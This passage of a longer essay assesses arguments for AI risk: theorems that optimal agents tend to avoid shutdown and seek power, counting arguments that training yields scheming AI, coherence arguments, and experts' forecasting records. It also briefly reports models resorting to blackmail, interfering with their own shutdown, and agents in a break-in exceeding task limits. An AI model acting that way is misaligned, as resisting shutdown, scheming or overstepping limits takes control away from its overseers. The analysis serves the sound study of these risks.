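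The thesis is plausible when stated in words but leaves a lot open. Bostrom did not have to say how wide the range of goals is. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's also require an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sceptics objected instead that people who feared power-hungry machines were projecting human instincts onto them, as LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019.

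Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at NeurIPS in 2021) by replacing the disputed words with definitions. They describe an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which is a list of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each other state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate, γ, a number between 0 and 1.

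They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy can earn starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent cannot change. The average is over many possible reward functions. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

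### A robot with four possible endings

Suppose a robot can either be switched off for good or go into a hallway, from which it can enter any of three rooms and stay there forever. Someone independently draws a reward for each state, with every value between 0 and 100 equally likely.

The switched-off state has a power of 50, the average of one draw, and the hallway has a power of 75, the average of the best of three draws. The robot has more power in the hallway only because it can still choose.

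If the robot is very patient, only its final state matters. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so in three-quarters of draws one of the three rooms has it and the best policy is to avoid shutdown. A completely impatient robot would compare only the rewards for being switched off and for standing in the hallway, and would avoid shutdown in half of the draws. Neither calculation involves fear, ambition or any other human instinct.

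The theorem does not depend on random draws. Suppose the designer deliberately gives shutdown a reward of 90 and the rooms 10, 20 and 30, so the robot will switch itself off. There are 24 ways to assign those four rewards to the four endings, and 18 of them give the 90 to a room. With any four different numbers, the largest goes to a room in 18 of the 24 assignments. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour something, they mean most of the ways to reassign a given function's rewards among the states.

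The result applies to Pac-Man, where a ghost that catches the player ends the game. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

This answers part of LeCun and Zador's complaint. An agent can have a reason to stay switched on even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. This doesn't settle whether the AI systems that companies train are agents of this kind.

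### What the theorem assumes

The main result about shutdown holds only under several conditions. The table sets them against the situation of real systems.

| Condition | Real systems |
|---|---|
| The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in | Most real tasks hide part of the situation |
| The agent follows an optimal policy | Trained systems are rarely optimal at complicated tasks |
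| The agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future | An agent that discounts the future may give up later options for an early reward |
| The larger set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and neither shares states with the remaining outcomes | Irregular chance events can spoil the match |
| Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally | Developers try to choose good rewards |

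In the general theorem, "most" means only that at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. The three-quarters figure comes from the robot example.

The more powerful position is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to more power than another but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because gaining the extra power is usually a detour.

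They acknowledge most of these limits, and they state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They only conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. They also write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others. A journalist who reports that mathematicians have proved AI will try to take over is therefore claiming more than the paper does.

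### From most reward functions to a trained system

The theorem is about what would be optimal for most reward functions. Using it to support the fear about what training will produce also requires a claim about how developers choose rewards and another about what a network learns from them.

Developers do not choose reward functions at random. The designer gave shutdown a reward of 90 on purpose, so the 18 rearrangements that favour staying on are no reason to expect this robot to resist shutdown. They would matter if the designer might easily have ended up with one of them by mistake.

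The claim about learning is less obvious. The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner himself argues that this is usually the wrong way to think about reinforcement learning. When a robot gets a reward for picking up litter, training strengthens whatever processes in the network led to that action, such as recognising litter and moving towards it. This need not make reward the network's goal, and any goals the network does have depend on details of training that the theorem leaves out.

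Turner has become much more critical of his own work since the paper. While he was developing the theory, another researcher objected online that optimal policies are irrelevant to real agents. For example, the optimal human, judged by number of descendants, would probably be born with an enormous amount of knowledge, but that doesn't help us predict how real people behave. Turner disagreed at the time, but later added a note saying that the critic had been right and that ignoring him was a serious error. He has also written that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking because he had misunderstood what reward does. He still thinks the results offer some interesting insight into agents that plan using an internal measure of what they want.

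None of this affects the proof. The referees at NeurIPS could check whether the conclusion followed from the assumptions, and as far as anyone has shown, it does. Turner doubts whether the assumptions describe the systems people worry about. A reader who treats publication at a leading conference as support for the whole argument would miss that difference.

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* dropped one of the strongest assumptions, that the agent is optimal, a year after NeurIPS published the first paper. It requires only that changing some setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect the agent's decisions towards different outcomes. Many agents that are more realistic meet this condition, including ones that settle for a good enough result. But the conclusion is still about most settings, so a reader has to know which setting training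 will produce.

### The philosophers' objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices would then be rational. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards choices that preserve the agent's existing desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that such agents may tend to keep their options open. These results support part of Bostrom's list. But Gallow argues that taking power from humanity might close off options, for example because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

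Even the modest items on the list are disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by three philosophers, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the claim that agents with different goals will all seek power is partly true but may not predict much, because often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is exactly the kind of agent Yudkowsky fears.

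Thorstad focuses on the difference between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe has to show that AI systems will want power badly enough to accept everyone else permanently losing theirs. A theorem about avoiding shutdown does not show this, because an agent could want to stay switched on in order to save whales.

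Thorstad also shows how much depends on how we divide up the states. In the robot example, we can replace the switched-off state with what he calls Dreamland, a sealed area that the robot can never leave, containing a hundred rooms where it can do nothing except count sheep. There are now 103 possible endings, and the best one is in Dreamland in 100 out of 103 draws, or about 97%. By the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would lock themselves in Dreamland and count sheep.

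If Dreamland would work, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. The more natural response is that a sensible agent would see the hundred rooms as practically the same and not care which it was in. But then the number of states, which the original argument relied on, no longer predicts what agents will do.

A defender can answer that most goals concern things in the outside world, which an agent cannot affect once it is switched off or locked away. This is a reasonable claim about what goals are like, and it explains why Dreamland seems absurd, but it does not follow from the theorem.

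Thorstad's last objection is that counting the possible bad values is a poor way to judge how likely an agent is to have them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap those numbers, but it does not follow that he might easily have become a robber. If the list also includes blackmailing and murdering her, most rearrangements give a crime the highest value, but he is no more likely to commit one.

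This objection works if training steers systems towards particular values reliably enough. Thorstad believes it does, but his evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That shows the model could tell right from wrong in a conversation, but the agents in the Hugging Face break-in also recognised the limits of their tasks and went beyond them anyway.

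### What experiments add

Experiments test the system that training has produced, so researchers do not have to guess which reward functions are likely. They can give a model a task, let it discover that someone is about to shut it down, and count how often it interferes. They can then change one instruction and repeat the test. A theorem about most reward functions could not give that rate or show that it depends on the wording of an instruction.

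By 2026 researchers had considerable evidence of this general kind, including the tests in which models resorted to blackmail and the records from the Hugging Face break-in. It shows that some trained systems take actions nobody wanted in order to reach a goal. The behaviour also varies with the model and the situation, which no one would expect from a theorem about optimal agents.

The experiments have the opposite weakness, which is that they test particular models. Applying their results to a superintelligence requires a theory of what will stay the same. A model that interferes with its own shutdown may be trying to finish a task, or it may be imitating stories about robots from its training data. These explanations lead to different predictions about more capable systems, and theorists can help by working out those predictions so that experimenters can look for the difference.

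### Coherence arguments

Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that pursue goals. Some theorists have tried to show mathematically that any sufficiently advanced AI will pursue goals.

One argument about advanced AI starts from the observation that inconsistent preferences can be expensive. Imagine a man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap a drink for one he likes better. After three swaps he has his original drink back and is three pence poorer. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Utility is a number for how much they value each outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. The argument is that an advanced AI would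 not let anyone exploit it like the man with the drinks, so it would act as if it were maximising expected utility and would therefore pursue some goal single-mindedly.

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, objected to the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function does not show that a system has a goal. A robot that only spins in circles is a perfect maximiser of expected utility if its exact history of spinning is given a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0. So is the man with the drinks, if he values that particular series of swaps. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point, that any history of behaviour is consistent with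 coherence. A theory that fits every possible behaviour fails the standard for explanation that Yudkowsky set in 2005.

The theorem is sound, and Shah did not dispute it. He showed that a conclusion people had drawn from it requires a further assumption about which utility functions an AI could have. Turner and colleagues make such an assumption by attaching rewards to states, so their agents cannot value a whole history for its own sake. Their model therefore rules some things out. For example, no reward function makes it strictly best to walk back and forth for ever between two rooms if the agent could stay in either.

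In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that coherence does not logically require goals, but thinks there is still a pressure towards them. An AI that already wants certain things and keeps wasting resources has a reason to become more consistent, and its developers have a reason to improve it. This weaker claim is more plausible than the original argument, but it is a claim about psychology and economics, which evidence could support or undermine. One researcher replied that the real gap was that nobody had explained what it would mean for an actual system to be a coherent maximiser in a sense that does not apply to everything.

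The dispute is also relevant to assessing people's judgment. For example, Ben Garfinkel has cited Yudkowsky's earlier confidence in coherence arguments as a reason to defer to him less.

### Counting arguments for scheming

A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. Arguments for expecting schemers often take the general form that *counting arguments in ai safety* describes: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

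Carlsmith set out the version for schemers in a report. An honest system needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any goal, since pretending to be helpful would serve nearly any long-term aim. More kinds of schemer than of honest system therefore score well, so other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by using it to prove something false. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, counting those with leading zeros, and researchers trained the network on 992 of them. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of 19,999 possible answers to each of the others. The number of such functions has about 430 million digits, and almost all of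 these functions fail on new problems. By this reasoning, the network should have memorised its examples and learned nothing about addition, but networks trained in this way do learn to answer new problems.

The example shows that counting functions is a bad way to predict what training will produce. Gradient descent strongly favours some functions over others, for reasons that researchers only partly understand.

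According to Turner, Hubinger agreed that nobody can validly count functions, but said his own arguments had never done so. Hubinger said they were about the number of ways to set a network's parameters, or an idealised weighting that favours simple programs. Counting parameter settings is more relevant because training more easily finds functions that many settings produce. But Turner said Hubinger also agreed that nobody understands the space of possible settings well enough to count them. Turner, who now includes his own two papers among the irrelevant counting arguments, concluded that the argument for scheming provides practically no evidence.

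Another reply was that overfitting, in which a system memorises its examples and fails on new ones, was a real problem until people found ways to avoid it. On this view, it was reasonable to expect overfitting beforehand, and nobody yet knows how to avoid scheming. This reply has some force, but scheming would be harder to detect, which should worry both sides. Researchers discovered overfitting by testing systems on new examples, where it shows up immediately, but a successful schemer would behave well in the test.

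Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said he considered experiments the most promising source of evidence about scheming. Belrose and Pope's example removes one reason to expect schemers, but it does not show that schemers are unlikely. Someone whose high estimate of the risk rested mainly on the counting argument should lower it, and someone with other reasons should state them.

### Where the assumptions come from

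All these arguments became easier to criticise once somebody stated them precisely. Thorstad could build Dreamland only because Turner and colleagues had said exactly what they were counting, and Belrose and Pope could copy the form of Carlsmith's argument because he had set it out in steps. Cowen is right to want this precision. The critics also needed different kinds of knowledge. A philosopher can find a gap between a theorem and the conclusion people draw from it, but someone who trains networks is better placed to say whether a network adopts its reward as a goal.

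*Where's the foom?* suggests a precedent for the model Cowen has in mind. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it. They could trust the answer because it rested on well-tested physics and because they chose pessimistic values where they were unsure.

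A calculation with good equations can still give a wrong answer if one of its assumptions is false. In 1954, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific under the name Castle Bravo. Its designers expected about 6 megatons because they assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the bomb's lithium, would hardly react. It did react, and the bomb released 15 megatons. An experiment on lithium-7 could have revealed the mistake, but rechecking the calculation would not have.

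## How to check an expert's track record

Few readers can test the assumptions behind an argument about advanced AI, but anyone can look up what its author predicted before and whether it happened. Checking is easy when the author gave probabilities for clear questions. Hardly anyone in the dispute over AI extinction risk has done that for long, so most checks rely on old essays and interviews and need more care.

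### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain scores 0.01 on that forecast if it rains (the square of 0.1) and 0.81 if it stays dry (the square of 0.9). Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

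Suppose that 60 out of 100 events happen.

| Forecaster | Score when the event happens | Score when it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Always says 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% for the events that happen and 10% for the others | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If 60% of the events happen, a forecaster who always says 90% does worse than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. A forecaster who always says 60% is perfectly calibrated but hardly more useful than the one who says 50%, because neither can tell which events will happen. Forecasters improve much more by giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

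Luck matters a lot when there are few forecasts. On a single event from this set, the forecaster who says 90% beats the one who says 60% six times out of ten. Over ten events, the overconfident forecaster still comes out ahead about one time in six. One famous success or failure is therefore weak evidence of anyone's forecasting skill.

People who argue about AI in public have mostly left scattered remarks without probabilities, and whoever collects those remarks can easily bias the result by choosing which to include. Anyone who has written about the future for twenty years has said enough foolish things for a selection of them to look damning, and probably enough shrewd things for the opposite. A fair check needs a rule for selecting remarks that is chosen before looking at the results, such as including every dated prediction in a particular book.

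Vague predictions are also hard to check. Someone who predicts that progress "will slow" without giving a date or a measure can claim success during any lull.

A long list of clear predictions can still mislead if those predictions were easier to make than the one the reader cares about. Forecasts of next year's test scores come much closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions than forecasts of what a superintelligence would do.

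### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

The best-known check of this kind in the AI debate is by Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance. In 2022, Yudkowsky began to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on this more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called "extremely high".

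Garfinkel's first example is about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials atom by atom. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought people were virtually certain to misuse it. He wanted superintelligence to come first because he saw it as the only way to manage the danger. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which originally set out to build AGI itself.

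In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass human abilities between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also started work on a programming language called Flare, and claimed in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language could realistically handle.

The third example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write a program that would then rewrite itself and rapidly become far more capable than people. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data. Progress since then has used enormous amounts of both, so Hanson's side of that argument has held up better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, which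 Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points.

Yudkowsky's reasons included the small size of the human genome, less than a gigabyte, and the large difference in achievement between humans and chimpanzees despite their similar brains. Garfinkel considers these reasons much too weak for such a dramatic forecast. For example, the program for a human-level mind might well be short and still need vast computing power to train.

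This part of the post also shows why a reader should check the quotations in any such list. Garfinkel writes in the main text that Yudkowsky, when pressed by Hanson, suggested economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. But a footnote quotes Yudkowsky saying that this "doesn't sound right" except for the final stage. He expected "some number of years" before the AI reached a critical point. The forecast is still extreme, as Garfinkel says, but most readers will remember the version in the main text.

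Garfinkel's remaining examples are about arguments. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the case for doom had serious gaps at the time, especially its reliance on a very sudden jump in AI's abilities. He also thinks Yudkowsky later overrated coherence arguments in the same way. Events haven't shown Yudkowsky to be wrong about any of this, so these examples are evidence of overconfidence only for someone who already agrees with Garfinkel about the arguments.

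Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full review would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He also estimated about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky already had many admirers and often drew attention to his own successes.

A full review should include a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. By early 2022, Yudkowsky had publicly put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at 16% or more. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects smoother progress, put it at 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky's forecast was closer to the outcome.

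After a long online discussion, Garfinkel published some second thoughts. He conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he had not weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against the obvious reasons for listening to him. He regretted not explaining that he had used the examples that came to mind after reading a lot of old material, and said he might drop the example about coherence arguments. But he stood by the nanotechnology example, which some readers had compared to a silly school essay, because few people that age decide that a new technology is about to kill everyone and then start an organisation to prevent it, and because the belief closely resembles the one Yudkowsky holds now.

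### Whether early insight deserves extra weight

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gave the strongest reply, arguing that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Ngo wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records than Yudkowsky have them because they never made any large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident. But he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that by this measure Yudkowsky had done better than almost anyone, since much of the effective altruism community had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

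Garfinkel answered that thinking originally and giving reliable probabilities are separate abilities, and that by 2022 people mostly needed the second. They already took AI risk seriously and wanted to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%. He later added that pioneers may have been early partly because they were overconfident, so the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

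Ngo proposed correcting for the overconfidence and still giving the corrected view some weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% confident in the claims behind his research and everyone else is 10% confident. A reader could halve his figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight, and give everyone else's figure the other 70%. The result is about 20%, which is twice what the reader would believe after ignoring him but far below 90%.

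Another participant objected that the exact probabilities can greatly change decisions. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would otherwise end humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the figure is below 50%, preventing the pandemic matters in more than half of them. Ngo replied that nobody should adopt one number from Yudkowsky's worldview without the rest, because Yudkowsky also thinks that most available AI safety work will fail, which makes spending more money on it less attractive.

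Ngo's point is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, and for a journalist to interview him about how AI could go wrong, but it doesn't help someone decide how far to trust his near-certainty. Garfinkel's list is relevant to that decision, even though it is selective, because several of the errors on it are confident forecasts of sudden and drastic change.

### The sceptics' predictions

LeCun has made confident predictions too. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he said that a system trained on text could never learn that when somebody pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not know it. By 2023, ordinary chatbots correctly answered that the object would move. Their answers count against his claim that the information was not in any text, although he could still say that a correct answer in words is not the same as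 understanding how objects behave.

When LeCun returned to the programme in March 2024, he argued mathematically that such models are unreliable (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). They write one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and each token has some chance of taking the answer off course. If that chance is 0.1% and the errors are independent, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun acknowledged that independence was a very strong assumption, and it turned out to be the flaw in the argument, because a model can correct its mistakes. In May 2026 METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, which would be practically impossible if the model could not recover from errors.

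LeCun's broader claim is harder to score. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him saying, while he was still at Meta, that training on text alone will "never" produce human-level intelligence. He said a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as a model gets from text that would take a person 400,000 years to read. Developers now also train their leading systems on images and by trial and error, so they may never test the claim as he worded it. He could still be right that language models are the wrong route, but he has set at least one definite limit that systems soon passed, which is worth remembering when he says what AI cannot do.

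Marcus has a more complicated record. In March 2022 he published an essay in Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), and he has been grading it ever since. Marcus, in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, lists what he argued in it:

- Scale is not everything.
- Nobody had a serious solution to understanding wholes in terms of their parts.
- Hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, were not going away.
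- Reliability would continue to be a problem.
- Misinformation and factual accuracy were unlikely to be solved soon.
- Large language models would not lead to AGI without a new paradigm.

Several of these claims have held up. Language models still make things up, and the companies that build them have added much more than scale, such as training models to reason at length before answering. But "not going away" would be true at any error rate above zero, so that claim doesn't commit Marcus to much. The last claim is unresolved, and people haven't agreed on how different a system must be to count as a new paradigm.

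The headline has held up less well. AI has since won gold at the mathematics Olympiad and beaten forecasts on one test after another. Marcus now says he suggested that deep learning "might be approaching a wall", which is milder than his essay's title. In Fortune (2025) he wrote that he "always knew" the gains from scaling "couldn't last forever", a prediction with no date. He admits he did not anticipate how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work. He considers the essay "bang on" in most other respects, including the slowing of "pure" language models, a category that excludes most of the systems that have improved since.

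Marcus opened the same essay with a failed prediction by Hinton. In 2016 Hinton told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now", saying it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists well after the five years had passed. Deep learning did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but Hinton had underestimated the difference between reading scans in a study and replacing a doctor, the mistake Brooks attributes to outsiders.

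A few quotations don't fairly represent these men's careers, just as Garfinkel's list didn't fairly represent Yudkowsky's. LeCun and Hinton were right about neural networks when most of their colleagues were wrong, and that was a harder call than any of the ones quoted here. But the examples do show that overconfidence isn't limited to people who expect catastrophe.

### What happens when many people forecast

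Asking a group the same questions at the same time avoids much of the problem with hand-picked examples. An early attempt, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), used 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. It found little difference between experts and non-experts. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they made the prediction. Katja Grace later reported an error in the analysis, so the comparison is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. The paper also compared the predictions with each other rather than with outcomes, since most of the predicted dates had not yet passed.

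The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much more ambitious. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its 169 participants made forecasts alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

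In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. They find this less surprising if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades.

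By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
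| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by saying 50% each time.

The experts' lead disappeared when the Forecasting Research Institute scored all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. One reason is that the experts were also more optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have known more about AI,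 or they may have expected every technology to advance faster.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters did not beat the simple assumption that nothing would change, or the assumption that current trends would continue. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or figures that change slowly. Such questions are easy to answer accurately, and accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well someone would judge an unprecedented technology.

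### The panel that began in 2025

The institute now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in a project called the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In a paper of the same name, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely with each other.

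So far, experts have tended to expect too little progress. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

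A commenter on that article pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI had already solved. The forecast was still much too low, but it missed by only a few problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides a second example. In the spring of 2026, panelists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Claude Mythos result, 3.1 hours, arrived before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

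The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts. On a ten-level scale of how much AI will affect society by 2040, superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average by 0.39, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. The superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts. Willingness to revise a forecast after a miss is a good sign in a forecaster, but Garfinkel could not find it in Yudkowsky's public writing.

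The panel has had trouble with the wording of its questions. For one question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute at first reported these estimates as the probability of each kind of progress, although a panelist could think rapid progress fairly unlikely and still expect some of the panel to see it. After readers objected, the institute corrected both its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's AGI forecast similarly depends on whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists. A vote gives the question a definite answer, but it also makes the forecast partly a prediction of how panelists will vote.

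### From near-term accuracy to extinction

The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-run accuracy to find out whose long-run forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks. But a modest link would have been hard to detect, because the participants differed little in accuracy and most of the questions were not about AI.

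Superforecasters earned their name on questions about the much nearer future. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. By contrast, 2100 was 78 years away when the tournament took place.

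Evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress doesn't show that the experts' higher estimate of extinction risk is right. Suppose one superforecaster thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving this century and would bring a 0.76% chance of extinction if it did, for an overall risk of 0.38%. If they became certain that AGI was coming, their estimate would double to 0.76%, still only a quarter of the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement would then be about what happens after AGI arrives, which test scores can't resolve.

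Faster progress could also make AGI more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. In the panel's most recent risk forecasts, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. On these figures, someone who went from being sure of slow progress to being sure of rapid progress would have to multiply their estimate by five. This is the best reason to care who predicted benchmark results correctly. But nobody has scored either risk forecast for accuracy, and an expert who is excellent at predicting how fast AI will progress could still misjudge the danger at any speed.

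Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show which group forecast better. If humanity survived, the experts' 3% forecast of extinction would get a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 0.00001, both nearly perfect on a scale where 0 is best.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find earlier evidence. It brought together 22 people in two groups, a "concerned" group that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and a "skeptical" group that put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do the most to change their minds. Such a question is useful only if the two sides give different probabilities for the answer or would react to it differently. If two experts expect the same events until 2030 and disagree only about what comes afterwards, nobody can tell from their records up to then which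 of them to believe.

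## How to read expert surveys and open letters

When readers can't tell from track records which experts to believe, they might ask what most experts think. The answer depends on who counts as an expert, which survey organizers decide when they choose whom to invite.

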